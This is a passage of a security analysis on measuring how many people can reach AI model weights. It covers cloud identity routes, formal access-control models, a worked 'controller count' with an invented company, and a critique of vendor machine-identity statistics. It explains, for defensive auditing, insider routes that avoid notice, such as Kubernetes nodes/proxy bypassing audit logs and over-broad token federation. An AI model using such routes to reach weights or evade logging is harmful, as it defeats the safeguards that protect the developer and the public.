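Administrators usually have to change something before they can read anything, and the change may leave a clear trace. For example, GitHub's audit log shows when someone changed an organisation's secrets and which personal account they used. This is a reason to worry less about administrators than about people who can reach the weights in one step without drawing attention, but only if somebody reads the log and the administrator can't alter it.

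### Administering the machine

On a Google Cloud machine with a service account attached, programs get the account's tokens from a local service, the metadata server. By default, any program on the machine can request one, even one running as the least privileged user. Anyone who can log in to the machine can therefore act as the service account. Google Cloud's examples of such access include SSH, a standard tool for remote login, and the Kubernetes command that opens a session inside a running container.

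Google Cloud can tie the two rights together through OS Login, which lets a person log in to a Linux machine by SSH only if they may also attach its service account. With an older method, Google Cloud checks this permission only when someone adds a login key to the machine's settings, so a person who has since lost the permission may still get in.

The Kubernetes permission nodes/proxy is especially misleading. It lets the holder run commands in every pod on a machine, even if the administrator granted only "get", which normally allows only reading. The Kubernetes project warns that these commands bypass the audit log.

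The machines that run pipelines need the same attention, because permission to read some code can be enough to gain control of an identity through them. Companies can connect their own machines, known as self-hosted runners, to GitHub. GitHub warns that anyone who can propose a change to a private repository, which generally means anyone who can read it, may be able to compromise such a machine and obtain secrets from it. Requiring approval to use a secret doesn't solve this, because jobs on the runner aren't isolated from one another.

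In all these cases, the storage log shows the service account reading data as usual. Any evidence of the person is in the machine's login records, which someone with full control of the machine might be able to edit. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this kind of access.

### What short-lived tokens change

Google Cloud and GitHub recommend replacing static keys with short-lived tokens. When a GitHub Actions job needs access to a cloud, GitHub issues a signed statement with details such as the repository, the branch and the person who started the run. The job presents the statement to the cloud, which checks the signature and whether the details meet a condition that an administrator set. If both checks pass, the cloud issues a temporary token for the machine identity. Google Cloud calls this Workload Identity Federation.

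The pipeline then has no key to store, so nobody can copy one from the repository or take one with them when they leave. A thief can still steal a token while it is valid. Google Cloud says that a stolen credential may work from anywhere by default, though customers can restrict where requests come from. Copying 1 TB before a one-hour token expires would require about 2.2 gigabits a second. Two machines in one data centre could transfer data that fast, but a developer with strict limits on outgoing data would probably block the transfer.

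People who use the other routes don't depend on a stored credential. An engineer with permission to request tokens can request a new one, and anyone who launches a program, rewrites it or logs in to its machine can use the new tokens the program gets. An administrator can grant themselves whatever permission they need. Expiry doesn't stop any of them, because the platform treats each new request as legitimate.

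Federation also relies on conditions that administrators can get wrong. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* tells customers to define at least one condition, so that untrusted repositories can't request tokens. The personal engineering blog sjramblings reports that researchers at the security company Datadog found AWS roles with no condition on where requests came from, so any pipeline on GitHub could have assumed them. If so, replacing keys with tokens had opened those roles to far more people than had held the keys.

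### Narrowing the other routes

Giving each job its own identity limits how much any one person can reach. If the evaluation and serving jobs share an account, everyone who can edit the evaluation code can act with the serving job's rights. Separate accounts prevent this, and the log then shows which job read the weights. Google Cloud recommends one service account for each pipeline, but default settings often work against this. Google Cloud's deployment service uses the project's default account to carry out deployments unless the customer changes it, and automated steps may share that account, according to *Cloud Deploy service accounts*. Depending on the organisation's settings, the account may also have the Editor role.

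On AWS, a company can get stronger separation by using several accounts, which are containers for its resources. PassRole works only within a single account. If the weights and the roles that read them have their own account, an engineer working in another account can't pass those roles to a job unless an administrator has let the engineer assume a role in the weights' account. In Kubernetes, separate namespaces serve a similar purpose.

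Separation mostly adds administrative work. The security training organisation SANS says that just identifying existing service accounts and what they are for may take extensive work. According to Yi, each AWS account needs its own billing details and phone verification, administrators have to repeat the same policies across accounts, and developers have to log in again to switch between them, although AWS's single sign-on service removes much of this burden. The burden would be greatest for small research projects that start and end every few weeks.

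Review and signing restrict what people can do by changing code. GitHub can require a designated team to approve any change to a pipeline's definition, and Microsoft's *Manage secrets in GitHub* describes a setting that makes a job wait for a reviewer's approval before it can use certain secrets. Signing then links the program that runs to the code the reviewers approved. The build system computes a fingerprint of the finished program and signs it with a key that ordinary engineers can't use, and the machine refuses to run any program without a valid signature. The signature check has to be set up, and Kubernetes' *Security* leaves approval of container images to add-on policy tools.

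Even if both controls work, an engineer can still direct the identity through its code if the reviewer is careless or dishonest. The people who administer the repository, the build system and the signing key become more important, because they can switch the controls off. A signature covers only what was in the package. If an approved training program reads the destination for its checkpoints from a separate settings file, somebody who edits that file can send the weights elsewhere without invalidating the signature.

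Review slows research much more than production. An hour's wait for a second opinion is manageable for a team that releases a model server once a week, but not for a researcher who changes an experiment twenty times a day. The developer could let researchers run unreviewed code only on small models or behind a restricted interface, but that would keep them from experimenting freely on the model they probably care about most. Emergency repairs also need a faster path, and anyone who can use that path without a second person's approval still controls the machine identity.

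Token conditions limit which code can obtain the identity. GitHub's signed statement contains a line that by default combines the organisation, the repository and usually the branch. GitHub shows how to require an exact match for this line on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Without such a condition, anyone who can run a pipeline in any of the company's repositories might obtain the token. If the condition specifies the main branch of one repository, that person also needs a way to get code into that branch. A developer can also accept only jobs that use a particular shared workflow, which a central team can maintain.

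The details are easy to get wrong. If a job refers to an "environment", GitHub's name for a deployment target such as production, the default line omits the branch. A condition that requires the production environment therefore doesn't check the branch, and the developer has to restrict the environment to the main branch separately. Until recently the line contained only names, so if an organisation gave up its name, the name's next owner could produce an identical line. Lines for repositories created after 15 July 2026 include permanent ID numbers, but those for older repositories generally don't unless administrators opt in or rename or transfer the repository.

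When a repository moves to the new format, an administrator has to update the conditions in the cloud, or the pipeline may lose its access. AWS may have made precise conditions easier to write. According to sjramblings, since February 2026 AWS has been able to check the repository, branch and environment separately instead of matching one combined line.

### Owners and controllers

Companies often record an owner for each service account. Google Cloud suggests putting a contact person in the account's free-text description. Changing the name there doesn't change anyone's permissions. The contact may be a manager who can't log in to any of the machines involved, or someone who has left the company. Service accounts are meant to keep working after people leave, and Google Cloud lists as an advantage that a pipeline can still deploy code once its author has left.

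"Owner" also has other meanings on these platforms. Google Cloud's Owner role does give people control, including the right to edit service account policies, and several people can have it on the same project. On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file names the people who review changes to particular files. They can block a harmful change if the repository requires their approval, but other people can also propose changes, and a repository administrator can drop the requirement. An "owner" column in a spreadsheet could have any of these meanings.

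A named owner is still useful, because somebody has to answer for the account and decide when to shut it down. Finding everyone who controls the account takes a different search. Google Cloud says that a service's security depends on the people who can manage or use its service accounts and those who hold the keys, and it recommends auditing the accounts, their keys and their policies. If the auditor also checks the enclosing projects and the membership of every group, this should find the people who can request a token, attach the account or edit its policy. It won't find the engineers who merge code into the program that uses the account, or many of the operators who can log in to the machines it runs on, because those rights are recorded elsewhere. For a training job that a whole research team edits, these engineers and operators may well be the largest groups of controllers.

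## Formal models of access, and a worked count

Even if a developer collected all of these access rules, group memberships, repository rights and lists of who can log in to which machine, it would still need a way to combine them. An engineer may control a pipeline that controls a server that can read the weights, but no single record contains the whole chain. Computer scientists have studied such chains since the 1970s. Their work explains which questions about access a computer can answer, and it provides most of what is needed to define the controller count precisely.

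### Readers who never appear in the table

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, typically a running program, and a column for each object that a subject can act on, typically a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as read, write or own. Subjects also have columns, because one subject can have rights over another. A service account therefore has a row as a principal and a column as a resource.

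| | Training account | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | Indirect read | None |
| **Training account** | None | Read |

Commands change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps. A step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give anyone the right to read it.

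One example in the 1976 paper is very close to the case in the table. A subject with the "indirect" right over another subject can read whatever that other subject can read. The command checks both rights, enters "read" in the researcher's cell for the checkpoint, and immediately deletes it, leaving the matrix unchanged. An auditor who inspected the checkpoint's column before or after the command would find only the training account, even though the researcher had read the file.

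Harrison and colleagues still count this as a leak, because a real program would copy the data between the two steps. In their definition, a command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leads to such a leak.

"Protection in Operating Systems" doesn't treat every leak as a fault, since any useful system lets some subjects pass on some rights. Before testing whether a particular right can leak, it advises the owner to delete from the matrix any subjects who could pass on that right but whom the owner trusts not to. The test then shows whether any other subject could pass it on.

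A controller count has to include those trusted subjects. Leaving out the administrators makes sense if the question is whether the weights are safe as long as the administrators behave. But a controller count measures how many people have to behave, and that includes the administrators. Two honest auditors could report quite different figures for the same company if only one of them left out the people the company trusts.

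### No general test, but an answer for a fixed list

The main result of the 1976 paper is that the safety question is undecidable. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every system and starting matrix, whether a given right can leak.

The proof builds a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, out of permissions. Each subject represents one square of the tape and "owns" the subject that represents the next square, which keeps them in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square, and another right marks the machine's position and state. Each of the machine's moves is a command that deletes some of these rights and adds others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm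 can predict this for every Turing machine, none can predict every leak.

No algorithm can settle the safety question for every system, but an auditor may be able to settle it for one system, or for one situation in it. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people have proved particular grammars unambiguous.

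The controller count is such a case because it uses finite lists of identities and permissions as they stand on a particular day, while the proof depends on an unlimited supply of new subjects. Each round of the search either adds an identity to the result or ends the search, so it can't go on forever.

If commands can't create anything, the search is finite and the safety question is decidable, but Harrison and colleagues show that it belongs to a class of problems that probably take exponential time. The hard cases involve commands that remove rights as well as add them, so the order of the steps matters. The controller count avoids this difficulty because its rule adds anyone who controls an identity in the set and never removes anyone. The order of additions therefore doesn't affect the result, and a computer needs to look at each control relation only once.

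Some real rules don't fit this pattern. If a developer bars anyone who can edit the serving code from approving its release, an engineer could gain the power to approve by giving up the right to edit. Removals are easy to get wrong even in theory. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li report two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about systems whose commands each perform a single step. They trace that error to a faulty assumption that such systems are monotonic, which roughly means that removals can be ignored. The undecidability proof uses a different construction and doesn't depend on that assumption.

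A count based on a fixed list also goes out of date. An administrator could create a new service account tomorrow and let ten more people use it. Today's count includes the administrator, who can already do this, but not the ten people who might gain access.

### How many people have to cooperate

Researchers responded to the undecidability result by studying systems with a fixed set of rules. In the take-grant model, a computer can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the system, a result associated with *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977). The model represents permissions as a graph, with points for subjects and objects and labelled arrows for the rights between them. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) gives four rules by which a subject, X, can change the graph.

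| Rule | What X needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Take | The "take" right over Y, which has some right over Z | X gets Y's right over Z |
| Grant | The "grant" right over Y, and some right over Z | Y gets X's right over Z |
| Create | Nothing | X makes a new subject or object and gets rights over it |
| Remove | Some right over Y | X gives up that right |

Someone who can request a service account's token has, in effect, the take right over the account. If the account can read a checkpoint, the person can take that read right in one step.

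In a graph made up only of subjects, anyone can obtain the right to read a file if somebody already has that right and a path of take or grant arrows connects the two people. The arrows can point either way. Suppose Ana has the grant right over Ben, and Ben can read the file. Ana can't take anything from Ben, but she can create a new object and give Ben the grant right over it. Ben then grants his read right to the object, and Ana takes it from there. When a path runs through passive objects, the direction of some arrows does matter, but testing whether someone can obtain the right still takes only linear time.

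Ana can't get access unless Ben helps, and Snyder points out that this version of the question presumes perfect cooperation from all users. In most companies, some path of this kind probably connects nearly everyone, so the test would return most of the staff. It would correctly identify who could get the weights if all their colleagues helped, but it wouldn't be much use for finding out what each employee could do alone.

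Snyder therefore considers theft, in which someone obtains a right although none of its original holders grants it to anyone. This is possible only if the thief can get the take right over one of those holders. A holder may still help by accident, as in one example where the holder gives the thief the take right over something else and the thief uses it to get at the holder's own rights. An engineer who lets a colleague log in to a seemingly harmless machine could make the same mistake if the machine runs under an account that can read weights.

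The paper also calculates the smallest number of users who must act for a right to spread, which it calls conspiracy. Each user's access set contains the user and every point the user can reach through a series of take arrows, with or without one grant arrow at the end. Rights can travel along a path where neighbouring access sets overlap. The number of conspirators is the smallest number of access sets that cover the path, plus one for every user who forms a "sink". A sink is a point whose neighbours on the path can all only take from it, or can all only grant to it, so rights cannot pass it unless that user acts too.

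A controller is someone who can gain read access to the weights without anyone else's cooperation. The researcher qualifies because the training account is passive, so he or she can take a read right from it without an accomplice. Ana and Ben have to act together, so listing Ana as a controller would overstate what she can do alone.

*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, used an extended version of the take-grant model to look for security weaknesses in an existing computer system and concluded that the model works for this purpose. This is encouraging evidence that such a simple model can fit real systems, but it comes from only one system, and the need for extensions suggests that the four rules alone leave something out.

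### Following a request back to a person

The take-grant model describes what people could do. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) offers a way to work out who was behind a request that has already been made. The team built its system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, where 50 researchers used it.

The main idea is a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A makes a statement, the system may treat B as having made it too. A request to read a file counts as a statement. The relation is transitive, so if A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C.

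A computer receives a person's messages only through a channel, such as a keyboard line or an encryption key, and has to work out whom the channel speaks for. Suppose a checkpoint's access list names the training account. A request arrives under a certain key, the key speaks for a researcher, and the researcher speaks for the training account. The system grants the request because this chain connects the key to a name on the list. An auditor can find the people with access by following such chains in the other direction, starting from the access list.

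Each decision to grant access therefore comes with a proof. Lampson and colleagues suggest writing the proof into the audit log, which would be much better than logging only the name of a service account. They also keep a person's name attached to a machine's work through identities such as "server for researcher", which means the server acting on the researcher's behalf. The server and the researcher must both agree before the server can use this identity. Kumar and colleagues describe a gateway with a modern counterpart, in which an AI agent exchanges a user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent. The gateway also supports two simpler ways to provide tokens, but neither preserves both names.

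Long computations are a problem for this approach. In the 1992 system, a delegation typically lasts about 30 minutes before it needs renewal, which works while the user is logged in. For a job that continues after the user has gone home, Lampson and colleagues propose an agent that renews the delegation on the user's behalf, but they say they haven't worked out the details. A weeks-long training run is an extreme case of the same problem. Giving the job its own service account solves it but removes the person from the chain.

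A program can also be a link in a chain. A machine computes the program's fingerprint, and someone signs a certificate stating that the fingerprint speaks for a trusted program. The confidential-computing designs for model weights rely on a similar check. A proof of access would then name the machine, the program and the certificate's signer, but not the engineer who wrote a harmful line of code. It would also leave out the machines' administrators, because Lampson and colleagues assume that each machine's hardware and operating system are trustworthy.

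Lampson and colleagues' theory also shows why a list of controllers is hard to complete, since anyone can let someone else speak for them without asking an administrator. They concede that this rule is too powerful in its general form. For example, if every member of a group speaks for the group, every member could admit outsiders.

Proving that someone is *not* in a group can be impossible. The 1992 system issues a separate certificate for each member and stores the certificates in places that needn't be secure. A certificate proves membership, but someone may still be a member even if no certificate is found. An auditor who counts the grants they find therefore has only a minimum, unless a trusted server or a single signed document holds the complete list. Lampson and colleagues mention both options and say that they reduce availability or performance.

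### Programs that act for two people at once

A graph of permissions can be correct in every detail and still give the wrong number of controllers, because the number also depends on what the programs do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" about the computing company Tymshare. Customers used a shared compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had the company's permission to write in its own directory, so that it could record statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One of them typed the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote over it, destroying the billing information.

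The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. An access matrix would have listed the compiler as able to change the billing file, but nobody would have thought to list the compiler's users. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the customer, with no way to keep the two apart.

The same thing could happen with weights. A tool that converts checkpoints from one format to another might let the user choose the checkpoint and the output folder, then read the checkpoint under its own service account. If that account can read the frontier model, anyone allowed to run the tool can get a copy, even if they can't change its code or obtain its credentials.

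Hardy also notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler the extra permission. A controller count can rise suddenly in the same way. For example, if an administrator gives the conversion tool access to one more storage bucket, two hundred people can gain the ability to reach the weights without any change to their own permissions.

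Hardy writes that Tymshare's first remedy was a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. He prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and users can't pass on a capability they don't have.

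The gateway that Kumar and colleagues built guards against the same risk by checking whether an employee may use a service account. They also describe the reverse, in which a misconfiguration gives an automated job a particular employee's token. If that employee is one of the few with named access to the weights, everyone who controls the job can use that access. So other people can control an employee's account too, and a search that follows only service accounts would miss them.

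Looking only at the access graph can also produce too many controllers. According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, people had wrongly "proven" that capability systems couldn't enforce some basic policies, such as taking back a right, because they assumed that a system controls access only through the arrangement of the graph. For weights, the graph might contain an arrow from a researcher to an evaluation program and another from the program to the checkpoint. Someone has to read the program to find out whether the researcher gets the weights or only a test score.

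### The controller count as a closure

These ideas lead to a definition that a computer can apply:

1. Start with every identity, human or machine, that holds a weight-read right. This is the identity inventory.
2. Add every identity that controls one already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. Count the people in the set, each of them once.

In symbols, with S₀ for the inventory and Sₖ for the set after k rounds,

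Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {x : x controls some y in Sₖ}.

The final set is the closure of the inventory under the relation "controls", and with n identities, the search for it ends after at most n rounds. The textbook *Access Control Systems* places the take-grant model in the same family, describing its information flow as a generalisation of transitive closure problems.

"Controls" has to cover any of the six routes for acting through a machine identity that a person can use alone. It should also cover anyone who can get the weights out of a program just by using it, as in the conversion example. If the developer leaves out a route because the records are hard to obtain, the resulting count is a minimum. The last step also needs care, because one engineer may have an ordinary account, an administrator account and an emergency account.

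The human headcount includes only the people in step 1, so it omits everyone added in step 2. The inventory may be smaller than the controller count if many people control the same account, or larger if one person controls many accounts.

The controller count can overstate the danger because it treats every control relation as usable. It doesn't account for whether a person could get a terabyte out of the building or would set off an alarm by trying.

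### Actions that need two people

The definition covers only people who can act alone. When a change to the pipeline requires both an author and an approver, neither can control the pipeline alone, but together they can. A list of individuals who can reach the weights is then incomplete, and the developer also has to identify the groups that can.

Lampson and colleagues write "A and B" for a compound identity that makes a statement only when both A and B make it. Under a two-person rule, the author and the approver jointly speak for the pipeline. Lampson and colleagues also mention a more complicated group, the US Congress, which speaks only when majorities of both houses agree. For simplicity, their own system lets any member speak for a group, and an access rule that lists a group's members works the same way.

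To test a particular group of people, the developer runs the search in the other direction. The developer starts with the group's members, adds every identity they can control alone or together, and repeats this with the enlarged set until there is nothing left to add. If the final set includes an identity that can read the weights, the group can reach the weights. The developer needs to report only minimal groups, which are those that would lose access if any member left. Otherwise, the report would list everyone who can act alone again in a pair with each of their colleagues.

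Among 131 people there are 8,515 possible pairs and 366,145 groups of three. A computer can easily check all of these, but the number grows quickly for larger groups. Most approval rules ask for two or three people, so a developer could reasonably stop at groups of three.

A rule that requires two roles is weaker than one that requires two people. In an example from Lampson and colleagues, an access list requires both a member of their research centre and a manager. Two people can satisfy it together, but a manager who works at the centre can satisfy it alone, because "A and A" is the same as A in the paper's logic. Similarly, an engineer who controls a service account with the right to approve changes would count as able to act alone despite the two-person rule.

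### A worked count

The developer in this example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company. It has five groups of staff, and nobody belongs to more than one. Five machine identities can read the weights. The table shows how many people in each group can read the weights in their own name, and how many control each machine identity.

| Group | People | Direct readers | Copying | Training | Evaluation | Serving | Pipeline |
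|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage engineers | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers | 60 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Serving engineers | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Other engineers | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Permission administrators | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **131** | **14** | **6** | **40** | **60** | **15** | **90** |

The 40 researchers who control the training account include the five who are direct readers. The administrators don't run any of the five accounts, but every administrator can grant themselves the right to read the weights.

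The human headcount is 14. Adding the five machine identities gives an inventory of 19.

The closure starts with those 19 identities. In the first round, the copying account adds the two storage engineers who weren't already in the set. The evaluation account adds 55 researchers, the serving account 13 serving engineers, and the pipeline account 45 other engineers. The two remaining administrators are added because they can give themselves access. These 117 people and the original 14 bring the controller count to 131. The search ends after the second round, which adds nobody.

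The five account columns add up to 211, but that total counts some people two or three times because they control more than one account. To count each person once, the developer needs lists of names that it can merge, not just a total for each account.

In this company, the headcount leaves out 117 of the 131 people who can reach the weights. If the developer withdrew the named permissions of all 14 direct readers, it could truthfully report a headcount of zero, and the inventory would fall to five. The controller count would still be 131, because each of the 14 either controls one of the accounts or can restore their own access.

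Now suppose the developer requires a second person to approve every change to the pipeline. The 45 other engineers could reach the weights only by changing the pipeline, so they can no longer do so alone. The 6 storage engineers, 60 researchers, 15 serving engineers and 5 administrators still can, 86 people in all.

If any of the pipeline's 90 controllers may approve a colleague's change, any two of the 45 engineers can still get a harmful change through together, which makes 990 pairs. If only serving engineers may approve changes, there are no such pairs, because every successful pair would have to include a serving engineer, who can already reach the weights through the serving account. Both versions of the rule leave 86 people able to act alone, so that number doesn't show which version is stricter.

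Next, the developer limits the evaluation account to fixed code that returns only scores. Researchers can still choose which model to test, but they can't make the account send them the model's weights. This works only if no single researcher can change that code, so we assume that such changes also need a second person. The 40 researchers who control the training account can still act alone, but the other 20 no longer can. That leaves 66 people who can act alone: 6 storage engineers, 40 researchers, 15 serving engineers and 5 administrators.

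| Arrangement | Human headcount | Identity inventory | People who can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 19 | 131 |
| Second approver for pipeline changes | 14 | 19 | 86 |
| The same, with evaluation limited to scores | 14 | 19 | 66 |
| Original, with 200 more serving accounts | 14 | 219 | 131 |

Together, the two measures remove solo access from about half the people who had it, but leave the headcount and the inventory unchanged. A developer that reported only those two figures could not show this improvement, and might prefer to spend its effort trimming the list of 14.

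The last row of the table adds 200 serving accounts to the original arrangement, perhaps one for each group of machines. The inventory rises to 219, but the controller count doesn't change because the same 15 engineers control all of these accounts. An outsider who saw only the inventory might think access had grown more than tenfold.

The 200 accounts still matter for security. Each has credentials that somebody could steal, and none of the three counts includes an outside thief. The inventory is a useful count of the accounts the developer has to protect and monitor, though it doesn't measure the number of people.

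One round of the search has found everyone so far, but a small change to the original arrangement shows why the definition calls for repetition. Suppose the pipeline account loses its right to read the weights but can still replace the program that runs under the serving account. The inventory drops to 18. The first round now finds 86 people and the pipeline account, which controls the serving account. Only the second round finds the 45 other engineers who control the pipeline account. An auditor who stopped after one round would report 86 people instead of 131, and might credit the developer with an improvement it hadn't made.

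This example shows that a headcount can miss most of the people who could reach the weights, and that an inventory can grow more than tenfold without one more person gaining access, but it doesn't show that either is common. The ratio of about nine controllers to each direct reader depends on the numbers chosen for the table. If the 14 direct readers were the only people who controlled the five accounts, and nobody else could grant themselves access, the controller count would also be 14 and the headcount would be correct.

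## Surveys and scans of machine identities

The worked example used invented numbers. Most real figures come from companies that sell identity security, many of which publish a ratio of machine to human identities. Most of these ratios lie between 17 and 144 to 1, although a ratio of 40,000 to 1 appeared in one headline. The ratios cover banks, factories, shops and technology companies, so they are better evidence of how machine identities accumulate in ordinary businesses than of how many an AI developer has.

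### How publishers arrive at a ratio

A publisher can ask managers how many machine identities they have, or it can count them with software connected to its customers' systems. The largest recent survey is Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), for which the market research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in March and April 2026. According to *Identity security gap widens as AI accelerates* (Malinga, 2026), the survey continues a yearly series by CyberArk, an identity security company that is now part of Palo Alto Networks.

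CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) reports the results of the previous edition, for which Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,600 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. Vanson Bourne writes in its *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025) that it tries to keep the scope and sample comparable from year to year.

*Managing Non-human Identities for an Effective Cybersecurity Program* (Thiemann and Marsh, 2024) reports a survey conducted for the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG). Its 367 respondents were a smaller and more specialised group of IT, security and engineering professionals in the US and Canada who work on securing machine identities.

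Entro Security uses its own software to count machine identities, which it calls non-human identities (NHIs). Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*, describes data from Entro's customers' systems. Entro's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) puts the ratio of non-human to human identities at 144 to 1 in the first half of 2025, up from 92 to 1 a year earlier. Two other security companies, Veza and Sysdig, also analysed data about their customers. BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge* reports Veza's ratio, and Quinn (2025), in *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1*, reports Sysdig's averages.

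| Source | Machine identities per human | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BetaNews, on Veza's data | 17 | Data about customers |
| Enterprise Strategy Group | 20 | Estimates by 367 professionals |
| Quinn, on Sysdig's data | About 45, by arithmetic | Average numbers of users and service accounts |
| CyberArk | 82 | Survey of 2,600 decision-makers |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | Survey of 2,930 decision-makers |
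| Entro Security | 144 | Data about customers |

The method alone doesn't explain the spread, since the lowest and the highest ratio both come from customer data.

### Why the ratios differ so much

Differences in definition probably explain much of the variation in reported ratios of machine identities to employees. Suppose a company with 100 employees runs 1,000 copies of a program under one service account. Each copy has its own certificate and requests a new token every hour. The company has one machine identity if it counts accounts, 1,000 if it counts certificates, and 24,000 if it counts the tokens issued in a day. The ratio could be 0.01, 10 or 240 to 1, but the company's security is the same in each case.

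Palo Alto Networks defines machine identities broadly, including service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities and AI agents (programs in which an AI model decides what to do next). Several of these are credentials, so the total may count one account many times. Elsewhere in the report, the company treats certificates and tokens as things that machine identities use to authenticate. It's hard to know which definition the respondents had in mind.

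Machines can be in the minority when machine identities are defined narrowly. BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority* reports, citing research from the security company Silverfort, that 35 percent of all user accounts are service accounts. If the rest belong to people, there is roughly one service account for every two human accounts.

The ratio also depends on how it is averaged. If nine companies each have 1,000 employees and 10,000 machine identities, and a start-up has 100 employees and 100,000 machine identities, the average of the ten companies' ratios is 109 to 1. Dividing all 190,000 machine identities by all 9,100 employees gives about 21 to 1, and the median company has 10 to 1. One unusual company can therefore account for almost the whole gap between ESG's ratio and Palo Alto Networks', even if both use the same definitions. Palo Alto Networks calls its 109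 an average, and SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* uses the same word for Entro's figure.

Sysdig (2025) announced the most extreme ratio in a headline, which put machine identities at 40,000 for every human. But the averages Quinn reports are 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, or about 45 service accounts per user. The executive summary of Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) has the wording "up to 40,000x", so the headline may describe a single customer. The 40,000 figure is also suspiciously close to the average number of service accounts, and somebody may have mistaken that number for a ratio.

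Survey respondents also may not know the answers. In the 2026 survey, about 86 percent were top executives or senior managers, and 84 percent said their organisation could at least moderately improve its awareness of what connectors and service accounts may access. They expected human identities to grow by 56 percent within a year. Few workforces grow that fast, so respondents were either thinking of accounts rather than people or guessing.

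The 2026 ratio is even harder to interpret because it includes AI agents. Palo Alto Networks says that 79 of the 109 machine identities per human are agents, which would mean 790,000 agents at a company with 10,000 employees. The other 30 are conventional machine identities. A year earlier, CyberArk's figure for all kinds together was 82. If few of those were agents, the number of conventional machine identities per person fell by more than half in a year. That is hard to reconcile with SANS' 2026 survey, in which 76 percent of organisations reported growth in their use of machine identities, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* (2026). More likely, respondents reclassified existing programs as agents, or the two questionnaires differed.

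Entro's growth figures are also hard to reconcile. Cabra reports 44 percent more machine identities than a year earlier, but a ratio of machine identities to humans that is 56 percent higher. For a fixed group of companies, both could be true only if the number of humans had fallen by about 8 percent. It seems more likely that Entro's customer base changed, in which case part of the ratio's rise from 92 to 144 came from having different customers.

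All the publishers in the table except ESG sell security products. But AppViewX's *Key Takeaways from the 2024 ESG Report on Non-Human Identity (NHI) Management* (2024) describes what appears to be ESG's survey as a partnership between ESG and AppViewX, a vendor in this market. Palo Alto Networks ends its report with a page about Idira, its identity security platform, and Biometric Update's *Palo Alto Networks launches Idira for human, machine and AI identities* includes the 109 to 1 ratio in its account of Idira's launch.

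A commercial interest gives a publisher a reason to prefer the broad definition and the dramatic headline, though it doesn't make a number false. It also affects who is in the data, because a company with few machine identities has little reason to become Entro's customer. Repeating the numbers adds no new evidence, and caveats tend to disappear along the way. ESG wrote that organisations "estimate" a ratio of 20 to 1, but the vendor Oasis Security wrote in its *2024 ESG Report* (2024) that organisations "now manage" 20 times more machine than human identities. The research paper *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) repeats ratios of more than 80 to 1 and up to 144 to 1 as plain facts.

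Many companies seem to have tens of machine identities for every person, at least on a broad definition, and the number seems to be growing. More exact figures depend on the publishers' choices, which they mostly didn't explain.

### How much the accounts can reach

CyberArk reported in 2025 that 42 percent of machine identities had privileged or sensitive access. In the 2026 edition, respondents said that on average 40 percent of machine identities had access to organisational data, compared with 42 percent of employees. "Organisational data" covers everything from customer records to intellectual property, so it is hard to tell from the 2026 figures how many of either group can reach an organisation's most closely guarded files.

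The surveys are more informative about how companies define privilege. In 2025, 88 percent of CyberArk's respondents said that their organisation applied the term "privileged user" only to humans. A year later, Palo Alto Networks asked respondents to choose among several definitions of a privileged identity, and only 15 percent chose the one that covers machine identities with access to sensitive data. Respondents can answer these questions with less guesswork than they need to estimate a ratio, because a security manager should know the company's own policy. A developer that applied the usual definition to its weights would review its researchers and administrators but leave out the training job's service account, so its access figure would be close to a human headcount.

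Scans can measure permissions directly. Cabra reports that 5.5 percent of the machine identities Entro examined on AWS had administrator rights. At that rate, an AWS account with 1,000 machine identities would have 55 with administrator rights. Each could probably give itself access to a storage bucket holding model weights in the same account. Cabra thinks the rate is higher at other organizations, because Entro's customers already take the problem seriously. That may be right, but customers may also have come to Entro because their problem was unusually bad.

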